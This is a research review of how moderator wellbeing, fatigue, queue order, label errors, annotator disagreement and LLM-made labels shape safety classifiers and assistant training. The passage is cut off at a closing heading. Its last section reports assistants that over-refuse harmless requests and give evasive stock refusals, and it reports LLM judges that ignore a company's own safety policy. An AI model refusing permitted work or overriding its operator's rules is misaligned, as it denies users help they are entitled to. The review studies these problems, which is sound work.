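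In both 2025 papers, moderators who coped through avoidance, such as denial or substance use, were more distressed. Gauthier and colleagues found that avoidance also predicted worse symptoms three months later. However, of the 89 people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved into moderation from customer support, half said that their wellbeing had improved.

### Whether distress leads to wrong labels

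None of these surveys covered the moderators' labels. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions and lower efficiency could serve as signs of stress during a shift, but did not test this.

Employers must already have data on moderators' accuracy, since the 2024 survey cites press reports that companies expect them to be right on more than 95% of items. To study how stress affects that accuracy, employers would also need health data, which moderators have good reason to keep from them. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, the moderators who worried about the confidentiality of the company's wellbeing services were also more distressed. A study that relied on volunteers might therefore miss the more distressed moderators, the people it most needed to include.

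*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the link between fatigue and accuracy. It measured both in 80 people who each reviewed 100 Korean news comments, and the participants were more tired and in a worse mood afterwards. But the paper compares group averages and does not report whether the most tired people made the most mistakes. Only 11 of the participants had worked as moderators, and a task lasting 18 to 26 minutes is a poor guide to the effects of doing the job for months.

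Even if distress does affect labels, the direction of the effect is uncertain. A moderator who is constantly on edge might see threats in harmless text, while one who has become numb might let real threats pass. Others might simply read less carefully. One of Park and colleagues' participants saw toned-down versions of the comments and could click to see the original wording. He found it less stressful not to look, and clicked only twice. This is a small example of avoidant coping, though the paper does not report how accurate his labels were. A consistent lean towards "harmful" or "harmless" affects a classifier differently from scattered mistakes, as the next section explains.

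It is also unclear how far the health findings apply to AI conversations. Many of the moderators in these surveys review images and videos, while someone checking an assistant's conversations mostly reads text. Text may be easier to bear, but a long exchange in which a user plans to hurt a child could be as disturbing as a picture. Gauthier and colleagues expect similar risks in red-teaming, where people deliberately provoke an AI system into harmful behavior, but they have no data on it.

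### Labels towards the end of a batch

Fatigue should change annotators' labels over the course of a task, and two studies have looked for such a change. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed labels from 908 annotators who rated tweets for hate speech and offensive language in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely to be called hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to be called offensive. Annotators called roughly 31% of tweets hateful at the start of a batch, so they used that label about 9% less often by the end.

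Beck and colleagues suspect that fatigue or boredom changed the labels, but they could not test this. After reading dozens of offensive tweets, annotators might also have come to see milder ones as acceptable, or have become better at the task. Nobody compared the labels with correct ones, so the later labels could be more accurate than the earlier ones.

The effect itself is also less certain than it looks. Each batch of tweets was in random order, but everyone who labelled a batch saw the same order. Only 60 different tweets appeared last, and if these happened to be milder than average, the same pattern would appear without any change in the annotators. The paper's margins of error treat all 44,550 labels as independent, although up to 15 people labelled each tweet. This makes a chance result look less likely than it is.

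If the effect is real, the order of the queue can bias the labels. If a company sorts flagged conversations by classifier score and shows the highest first, borderline conversations come last, when annotators are least inclined to mark anything as harmful. The next classifier then learns that borderline conversations are mostly harmless. Shuffling the queue, as Beck and colleagues recommend, would spread the effect evenly over all kinds of conversation but would not remove it.

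Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a much larger change over a longer period. Three students spent about ten weeks labelling 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

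Over the same period, the students' average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, mainly because of two of the three students. The researchers interpret this as a sign of inattention, but the evidence is weak. With the label shares in the final dataset, an attentive annotator reading tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 on average, only slightly shorter than the late runs.

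Speed did not explain the loss of agreement either. The students' biggest gain in speed came early, while agreement was still high, and agreement dropped most sharply after their pace had levelled off. The best predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
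| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The gaps grew in the later batches, when the students had coursework deadlines and exams. The researchers therefore suspect that outside pressure spread the work out and made it less consistent. The high agreement in the top row may have another explanation, since three people who reach the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together and discussing it. The software hid the students' labels from one another but could not stop them from talking. If they did confer, the early agreement was inflated, and some of the later decline would reflect people working alone.

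Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three tired people can agree on a wrong label. The tweets were about everyday subjects and politics, so the study shows how labelling can change over a long project, but not how abusive content affects the people who label it.

### Repeated exposure to false claims

Moderators often see the same claim many times, and people tend to find repeated statements more believable. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 199 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, most of them in India and the Philippines.

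The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Repetition raised belief in true and false headlines by a similar amount, so the moderators could tell true from false about as well among repeated headlines as among new ones.

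In a later experiment with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. For this group, repetition did not make false headlines more believable. Moderators who enforce a misinformation policy have to consider accuracy, so the effect of repetition may be weaker at work than in the first experiment.

The researchers warn that repeated exposure could lower the quality of training data, but they did not measure any moderation labels. Most categories of misuse of an assistant do not depend on whether a claim is true, so a reviewer can recognize a threat or a request for help with a weapon without believing anything in it. Repeated exposure would matter more when a user asks for an article promoting a false cure that the reviewer has already come across 50 times.

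### How a category changes when abuse is common

A moderator's standard can also shift with the mix of cases in the queue. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, demonstrated this kind of shift first with colored dots. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not to be. The shift also occurred when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to stay consistent.

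People made the same shift with more complicated categories. Participants judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and they rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. Levari and colleagues use the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for this tendency to widen a category as its members become less common.

Abuse is much more common in a flagged queue than in ordinary traffic. In one experiment, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, and the effect reversed, with people calling fewer of the in-between dots blue. They did not test an increase with faces or proposals.

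If the reversal also applies to abuse, moderators who spend all day on a flagged queue would narrow their idea of harm. A veiled threat might look mild after a dozen graphic ones, and a classifier trained on the resulting labels would miss borderline abuse. The same moderators would widen that idea again when they reviewed a random audit sample of all traffic, which contains little abuse. They might then label conversations harmful that they would have let pass in the queue, so the company would overestimate how much harm its flagging system misses.

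But there is also good evidence for the opposite pattern, in which people searching for rare things, such as weapons in luggage or tumours on scans, tend to miss them more often because they get used to answering "no". Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, explain that which pattern appears depends largely on what people know. If people learn after each case whether they were right, or know in advance how common the target is, they lean towards the more common answer. Concept change tends to appear when they have neither kind of information and the category has no clear boundary.

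| What reviewers know | If abuse becomes rarer | If abuse becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, share of abuse unknown | More borderline cases called abuse | Fewer borderline cases called abuse |
| Feedback on each case, or share of abuse known | Fewer borderline cases called abuse | More borderline cases called abuse |

These are predictions for moderation, since none of the experiments used abusive conversations.

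Lyu and colleagues tested how feedback affects people's judgments of white blood cell images, some of which showed blast cells, often a sign of leukaemia. Novices judged whether each image showed a blast cell, and the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through. Novices who started with feedback became much more reluctant to call a cell a blast cell when blast cells became rarer. They stayed just as reluctant in the next round, which had no feedback, even though half of the images at the start of that round again showed blast cells. Feedback had a similar but smaller effect on medical professionals.

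Without feedback, both novices and professionals changed their standard little or not at all, so the experiment did not reproduce the concept change that Levari and colleagues had found. Blood cells have a clearer standard than shades of blue, and a detailed moderation policy may likewise limit the shift by giving reviewers a firmer standard.

Moderators probably fall between the two rows of the table. They rarely learn right away whether a label was correct, but they know that every conversation they review was flagged. Radiologists are in a similar position. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, notes that cancer might appear on 0.5% of images in a breast screening programme but is much more common in cases referred after a suspicious first result. A moderator who expects most flags to be right may confirm too many of them, and a classifier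 trained on those labels would then repeat the previous classifier's false alarms.

A company could test whether reviewing a lot of abuse makes its moderators stricter or more lenient by placing the same borderline conversations in two queues, one full of abuse and one with very little, and comparing the labels. It would need enough borderline conversations to distinguish a shift in standards from ordinary disagreement.

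Replacing the moderators with a model might not remove the problem. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a paper on whether AI models show the same effect as people, found that a standard model for learning from sequences favoured whichever category had become more common. A model that kept learning from a queue full of abuse might therefore label too many conversations harmful. One that judged each conversation without updating on earlier ones would not drift for this reason.

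### What protective measures do to distress and accuracy

A tool that spares moderators some distress could also hide details they need to label content correctly. Few of the studies test for both effects.

Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to review disturbing images that were blurred, grey or unchanged. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and the groups had similar numbers of unwanted memories afterwards. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

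In a second study, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% preferred the unchanged images, and again the researchers found no significant difference in mood or anxiety. Neither study shows how the tools affect accuracy, because the researchers excluded people who made too many mistakes, including 55 in the first study. According to Park and colleagues, earlier experiments found that blurring and greyscale did not make moderators less accurate, but working moderators have told researchers that the tools make it harder to work accurately.

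Pleasant pictures during breaks seem to make experienced moderators feel worse. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had 387 people, nearly all with moderation experience, review offensive posts with a 30-second break after every 20. Some saw baby animals or beautiful landscapes during the breaks, and others saw only the words "Take a break!" Among people with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures were more tired and distressed afterward than those who did not. Less experienced people showed no significant difference. Participants chose one of three identical-looking links instead of being assigned at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Cook and colleagues had suggested that cute pictures might make people more careful, but they report no results on accuracy.

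HateBuffer is the only one of these tools with full results for both. It covers up the target of a hateful comment and replaces offensive wording with something milder, and moderators can click to see the original. Park and colleagues divided their 80 participants into four groups of 20, and each group reviewed the same 100 comments in a different version. Exactly half of the comments were hateful, so the share of harmless comments that each group deleted follows from its accuracy and recall:

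| Version | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original text | 79% | 62% | about 4% | 18 minutes |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | about 4% | 18 minutes |
| Wording softened | 80% | 67% | about 7% | 26 minutes |
| Both, with originals on request | 79% | 71% | about 13% | 25 minutes |

Park and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or recall. But each group had only 20 people, and recall ranged from 5% to 98% among those who read the original text, so they could easily have missed a real drop of ten percentage points. Hiding the target is the riskiest feature for accuracy. Some participants said they could not tell fair criticism from hate speech without knowing whom it was about, and some later wanted to delete comments whose slurs the tool had concealed.

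Two groups can also be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. People who used the full version were as accurate overall as those who read the original text, but they deleted more of the hateful comments and about three times as many harmless ones. If this difference is real, a classifier trained on their labels would catch more abuse but also flag more harmless comments.

The tool did not measurably reduce fatigue or improve mood, although 75% of the people who read softened wording felt it protected them. They also spent over 40% longer on the task, which may have offset the benefit of milder language. For a moderator with a daily quota, the extra time could also be stressful.

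HateBuffer did clearly lower severity ratings. All three groups that used it gave the hateful comments average ratings of 3.56 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.94 for the original text. A company that asks moderators only whether to delete a comment might never notice this change. But if it also trained a classifier on their severity ratings, the classifier would learn to rate the original, harsher wording as milder than people find it.

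## How disagreement and wrong labels pass into the model

How much wrong labels harm a model depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Scattered mistakes mostly make a classifier less certain, while mistakes that cluster on a topic, a dialect or a group of people teach it a false rule. Some labels are neither right nor wrong because careful reviewers disagree about where harm begins, and a majority vote removes that disagreement from the training data.

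### Errors in a review queue

Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged conversations are harmful, and reviewers correctly label 90% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones. They then label 90 harmful conversations and 45 harmless ones as harmful, so a third of their "harmful" labels are wrong.

| Harmful conversations recognized | Harmless conversations cleared | Correct harmful labels | Wrong harmful labels | Share of harmful labels that are wrong |
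|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 95% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 80% | 95% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 45% | 95% | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

If the reviewers clear only 90% of the harmless conversations, half of their harmful labels are wrong. They would have to miss more than half of the real harm for the same share to be wrong, because most of the queue is harmless. The harmless labels are much more accurate, with only 10 of 865 wrong in the first row.

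The same reviewers' harmful labels would be far more reliable if the flags were more precise. If 500 of the 1,000 conversations were harmful, the reviewers would correctly label 450 as harmful and wrongly label 25 as harmful, so about 5% of their harmful labels would be wrong.

### Scattered errors and errors with a pattern

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which shifts labels in a consistent direction. An annotator who always misjudges one topic makes systematic errors.

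A classifier can survive a surprising amount of random error. Take the last row of the table, where half of the harmful labels are wrong. If p is the true probability that a conversation is harmful, and the reviewers' mistakes are random, then:

chance of a harmful label = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A classifier that fits these labels perfectly gives clearly harmless conversations a score of 0.1 instead of 0, and clearly harmful ones 0.9 instead of 1. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but the ranking is unchanged and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the same conversations. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that process images and text, uses the same rule, that swapping a share ε of the labels at random multiplies a measured difference by 1 − 2ε on average and so can only make it smaller.

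The 45 wrong harmful labels in the first row could all fall on a group of 60 harmless conversations in which someone is trying to locate another person. Three-quarters of that group would then be labelled harmful. A classifier that cannot tell the mislabelled conversations from the other 15 would score all 60 at about 0.75 and block them. The reviewers would still have cleared 95% of harmless conversations, so their overall accuracy would look normal.

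Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and patterned label errors. They trained a small model on 2,818 examples of tasks such as sending a customer's message to the right department, after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. A random error could be any of the other options, while a patterned error was always the option that the model most easily confused with the right one.

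| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Clean examples that would give about the same accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | – |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 1,098 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | – |
| 20%, patterned | 79.4% | 455 |

Replacing 20% of labels systematically did nearly as much damage as replacing 40% at random. Random errors also made the model underconfident, as expected from the formula. But each result with noisy labels comes from a single training run on text written and labelled by a language model, and the tasks had little to do with safety. Khan and Misri also used the test examples to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference between systematic and random errors.

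Wrong labels seem to matter more than other flaws in the data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared them with typing and grammar mistakes across several tasks and models. Wrong labels harmed performance the most, while the other two occasionally improved it slightly.

### How the form changes the labels

Even the layout of a form can produce systematic differences in the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the US label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the form, all with the same definitions, and collected three labels per tweet from each version.

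The researchers then trained BERT separately on the labels from each version, repeating the training ten times. They tested every model on the same 750 tweets, using labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy below is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

| Version of the form | Labels of offensive language | Labels of hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate |
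|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The fourth version produced a quarter more hate speech labels than the first. Kern and colleagues suggest that people who saw both questions on one screen may have ticked one box and moved on, or thought too hard about the difference between the two categories. In the last two versions, people went through the same tweets twice, so fatigue may have affected the second round. The study has no correct labels for comparison, so it cannot show which version is best.

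The models differ little in accuracy, but their predictions show more clearly which differences in labeling persist after training. On offensive language, the four models trained on labels from separate questions agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90 (on the same scale as kappa). The model trained on labels from the single-screen form agreed with them less, at 0.68 to 0.75. Annotators using that form had applied the label least often, so the form probably led the model to learn a different standard.

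On hate speech, the models agreed with one another much more (0.75 to 0.84) than the majority labels from the five forms did (0.48 to 0.60). Much of the disagreement between those labels was probably random, and training averaged it out.

### Disagreement that is not error

In the queue example, every conversation had a correct label. But careful people who read the same policy will still disagree about many conversations. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, review research on how people differ in what they see as hateful. In one study, people with more prejudice against Black people were less inclined to see speech attacking them as a hate crime, and more inclined to defend it as free speech. In another, people with more empathy thought hate speech did more harm. Professional moderators also disagree, and two who labelled the same comments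 reached a kappa of only 0.46.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports annotator agreement (alpha) of 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a set of chatbot conversations labelled for safety. Annotators' demographics, especially age, helped predict their toxicity ratings but were little help in predicting their safety ratings.

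A majority vote turns this disagreement into a single label. Suppose 40% of careful reviewers would call a conversation harmful. A panel of three drawn at random would label it harmful about 35% of the time, so the label depends on which reviewers are drawn. The model is trained only on that label, which doesn't show that the case was close.

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found 48 that chose labels by simple majority vote and nine that discarded disputed items. Discarding these items removes borderline cases from the training data. If the team also discards them from the test data, the model looks more accurate than it is. More than half of the datasets did not report their annotators' demographics, so nobody can check whose views the majority represents.

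An alternative is to train on the disagreement. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried this on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the training posts. The researchers trained one model on the majority labels and another on the share of votes for each label. A third model learned to predict how each of 106 annotators would label a post, then averaged those predictions.

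| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong, hateful or offensive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

The last column covers posts that annotators agreed were at least offensive but did not agree were hateful. Keeping the disagreement made the models less confident when they were wrong about these posts, which would help a company decide which ones to send to a human reviewer. It did not make the models more accurate, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be solved earlier, when people label the data. But accuracy is an odd test here because it requires one correct answer per post, which is least justified for these posts.

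Most of these disputes seem to come from annotators using different thresholds rather than from carelessness. Annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions, and their highlights overlapped about as much when they chose different labels as when they chose the same one, so they had apparently noticed the same things.

### Why raters disagree about AI conversations

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied DICES, a public dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation was rated by 123 people, who were supposed to judge only whether the chatbot's reply was safe. The researchers used each person's ratings to derive a short set of rules that predicted them, then compared these rules with ones derived from safety experts' labels.

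Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot had responded safely. A reward model trained on such labels could penalize an assistant for a good reply to a bad message. Clearer instructions should prevent these errors.

Other disagreements arose because the policy did not clearly cover some kinds of reply. Some raters thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without correcting the user, or to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe.

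Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot later steered the conversation to Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Such examples are compatible with the weak demographic effect reported above, which appears to come from the same dataset, because groups can differ sharply on a few conversations even if age or education predicts little across all 350.

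For most groups, the researchers found conversations that the group considered unsafe but the majority overall considered safe. They suggest adding the groups' own rules to the majority's so that a model reflects these views. But by design, a rule can only make a conversation more likely to count as unsafe, so adding every group's rules would produce more flags without removing any false alarms. The method therefore cannot represent a group's view that the majority is too strict, which speakers of African American English might hold about labels that treat their dialect as abusive.

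### What a reviewer cannot see

Policies often depend on facts that are missing from the text a reviewer sees. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* compares social media policies with research on detecting abuse, and finds that the policies frequently refer to the intent of a post's author but the datasets and detection systems mostly leave it out. The classifier ToxicBERT, for example, flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat.

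Reviewers who see only an excerpt of a conversation with an assistant may miss an earlier message that sets up a novel, or a later one that explains a request. Suppose they see 100 excerpts in which someone asks how to find an ex-partner's address. Ten users want to stalk the person, and 90 explain elsewhere in the conversation that they have to serve court papers. The excerpts look the same, so the reviewers have to give them all the same label. If they are told to mark doubtful cases as harmful, they produce 90 wrong labels on one topic, and the classifier learns to score the question close to 1.

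Reviewers who could read the full conversations would label 10 harmful and 90 harmless. A classifier that received only the excerpts would then learn a score of 0.1, which is the correct probability given only the excerpts. The company could still be cautious by choosing a low threshold. If it also used the "when in doubt" instruction, it would apply that caution twice, in the labels and in the threshold.

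Longer excerpts do not solve every labeling problem. A nurse asking about lethal doses may never mention her job, and a reviewer cannot verify it if she does. Reading more also takes longer and exposes more of the user's private life. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* warns that extra context can also reduce agreement, because people interpret it differently.

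Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that judging requests in isolation may lead to unwanted refusals. Their test, *CASE-Bench*, pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, about 21 people judged each request in each context. If their judgments match the intended contexts, any single label for a request is wrong in one of its two contexts.

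Misreading a request can reverse which of an assistant's replies is rewarded in training. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) shows how this can happen. In the paper's system, a language model records facts about a request, such as its topic and whether it asks for a specific method, and written rules then rank the possible replies. If the topic is sensitive and the user asks for a method, the rules treat a refusal as justified and an informative answer as harmful, even if the request is for a story. The custody question would probably count as a request for a method on the topic of privacy, so the rules would prefer a refusal. The system has no field for a user's profession or legal obligations.

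Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 pairs of replies ranked this way, which lowered its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones from 45.2% to 40.8%. They also trained it on the same pairs with labels from an earlier version of the ranking method, which interpreted the request separately for each reply instead of once for both. With those labels, the refusal rate was about three percentage points higher. The comparison was exploratory and covered five training runs, but it suggests that inconsistent readings of a request can cause some needless refusals.

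### Labels made by language models

A language model does not get tired and can read a whole conversation in seconds, so it should avoid many of the scattered errors that people make. *Protect* (2025), which describes a moderation system of the same name, reports that a larger model relabeled the system's training data and changed about 21% of the labels, mostly by clearing items wrongly marked as violations.

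Two other developers found mistakes in the labels of public benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that 77% of the prompts labeled harmful that its classifier seemed to miss were actually harmless, such as obvious exaggeration or paraphrasing exercises. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which benchmarks labeled prompts safe that arguably deserved a flag. Both developers were reviewing cases where a benchmark's label differed from their own model's output, which gave them a reason to favor the model. They also reviewed only these disagreements, so, as with OpenAI's label audits, they could not find cases where the label and the model were wrong in the same way.

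These shared errors matter most when a model's labels train another model. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, divide the trained model's error into two parts:

total error ≈ labelling model's error + error from learning those labels

More examples reduce the second part of the error but not the first. In one test, Lu and Smith trained a classifier to separate hate speech from offensive language in tweets. Its average F1 score was 75.2 with the dataset's original labels, 65.2 with labels from a 3-billion-parameter language model, and 56.5 with labels from a 7-billion-parameter model, though the last result varied a lot between runs. These models were small even in 2025, and current ones should label much more accurately. But the first part of the error disappears only if the labelling model makes no consistent mistakes.

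Language models' mistakes tend to be consistent. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that their errors, unlike random noise, depend on how the categories are related. In Khan and Misri's experiment, errors of roughly this kind did more than twice as much damage as random ones.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, traced one source of consistent error by giving 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, altered safety policies. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. The correct label changed for more than 15% of the prompts in one dataset, but the models changed only about 5% of their answers. Removing the policy barely affected their accuracy, as measured against the standard policy.

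The models could mostly interpret the altered rules correctly. When the researchers asked them to sort the same prompts into categories "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, the models adapted more than twice as well. Their earlier training on what counts as safe seems to have interfered. A company that uses such a model to label flagged conversations may therefore get labels that follow the safety policy of the lab that trained the model instead of the company's own.

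Context helped when it filled a gap in the models' knowledge. Explaining recent slang raised their average F1 score by 0.06. This does not show that they would make good use of information about a user's profession. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which safety models missed many harmful cases when they had to take a user's profile into account.

The labels also depend on which model assigns them. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. A model can also fail to label prompts on certain topics. In Lyu and Rahmani's test on 200 prompts, their labelling model gave unusable output for eight, all harmful prompts about self-harm. The system creates no training label in such cases, so self-harm would be underrepresented in the data.

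The evidence on demographic bias is more reassuring. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels with people's on four datasets and found no substantial differences between demographic groups in how well the models agreed with them. The choice of model, the prompt and how much the people disagreed among themselves affected agreement far more.

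Similar cases are also difficult for models and people. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 people and three reasoning models which of two invented posts was more likely to break a policy. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer and the models wrote considerably more reasoning. A company could ask a person to review cases where a model's reasoning is unusually long.

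Lu and Smith looked for doubtful labels another way, by prompting the 7-billion-parameter model several times with different examples, and used human labels wherever its answer changed. The classifier's F1 score on the tweets rose from 56.5 to 74.1, almost as high as with only human labels. Neither method would catch a mistake that the labelling model makes quickly and repeats every time.

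## How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

An assistant trained to refuse harmful requests often starts refusing harmless ones with similar wording. Its training examples show which prompts to refuse, but not which part of each prompt is the reason to decline. If most of the training prompts that mention filing cabinets are about burglary, the assistant can learn to refuse ordinary questions about filing cabinets.

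Experiments on small models support this explanation. They also show that refusals spread less when developers add harmless examples with the same wording, or replace stock refusals with reasons. But people wrote or collected the harmful prompts in these experiments to attack a model. No published study appears to have tested how training on flagged conversations affects an assistant's refusals.

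### What the training objective rewards

Developers usually train on a mixture of harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with answers. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) write the quantity that training minimizes as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts with answers)

The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the paired reply, so it is large when that probability is low. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on refusing. When α is 1, the harmless examples don't affect the total loss, so a model can minimize it by refusing everything.

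Suppose the phrase "find someone's address" appears in 40 harmful training prompts and 2 harmless ones, and a very simple model can see only whether a prompt contains the phrase. If h is the number of harmful prompts with the phrase and b the number of harmless ones, the loss is lowest when:

chance of refusing = αh / (αh + (1 − α)b)

With α at 0.5, the model should refuse 40 times out of 42, or about 95% of the time. Adding 20,000 harmless prompts about recipes and essays would not change that rate, because none of them contains the phrase, but 38 harmless prompts that do contain it would lower it to 50%.

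A real model receives the whole prompt, so it could learn to refuse because of the stalking instead of the phrase. But if the two nearly always occur together in the training data, both rules fit that data about equally well, and the training objective does not favor the right one. Classifiers trained on abusive tweets similarly learned to treat the word "football" as a sign of abuse.

A model can learn to refuse harmless wording that appeared in harmful training prompts. Xue and colleagues call such wording a refusal trigger and suggest that even "Can you help me" could become one.

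### Evasive assistants and the data behind them

Anthropic ran into over-refusal while building one of its first assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how paid workers chatted with a model and tried to provoke harmful replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that workers were told to "make the AI behave badly" and could choose topics they were comfortable with. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The dataset contains about 44,000 of these comparisons, plus 118,000 from conversations in which workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply.

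Bai and colleagues found that early versions of their assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was enough to score well on a harmful prompt, and learning to give it was much easier than learning to be useful.

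Workers continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, which made this worse because the data then contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request after the first turn. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of ordinary prompts in training.

They also found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on flagged conversations might likewise prefer the less helpful answer to an ordinary question. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained a harmfulness-scoring model only on conversations from Anthropic's attack data, and it rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. Adding 2,000 helpful examples corrected this.

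Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's assistant had become evasive because workers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. They also report that a single objectionable message could make the assistant evasive for the rest of the conversation. Their new method had a model criticize and rewrite its own replies according to written principles. The resulting assistant still declined harmful requests, but explained its objections.

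#### The later audit

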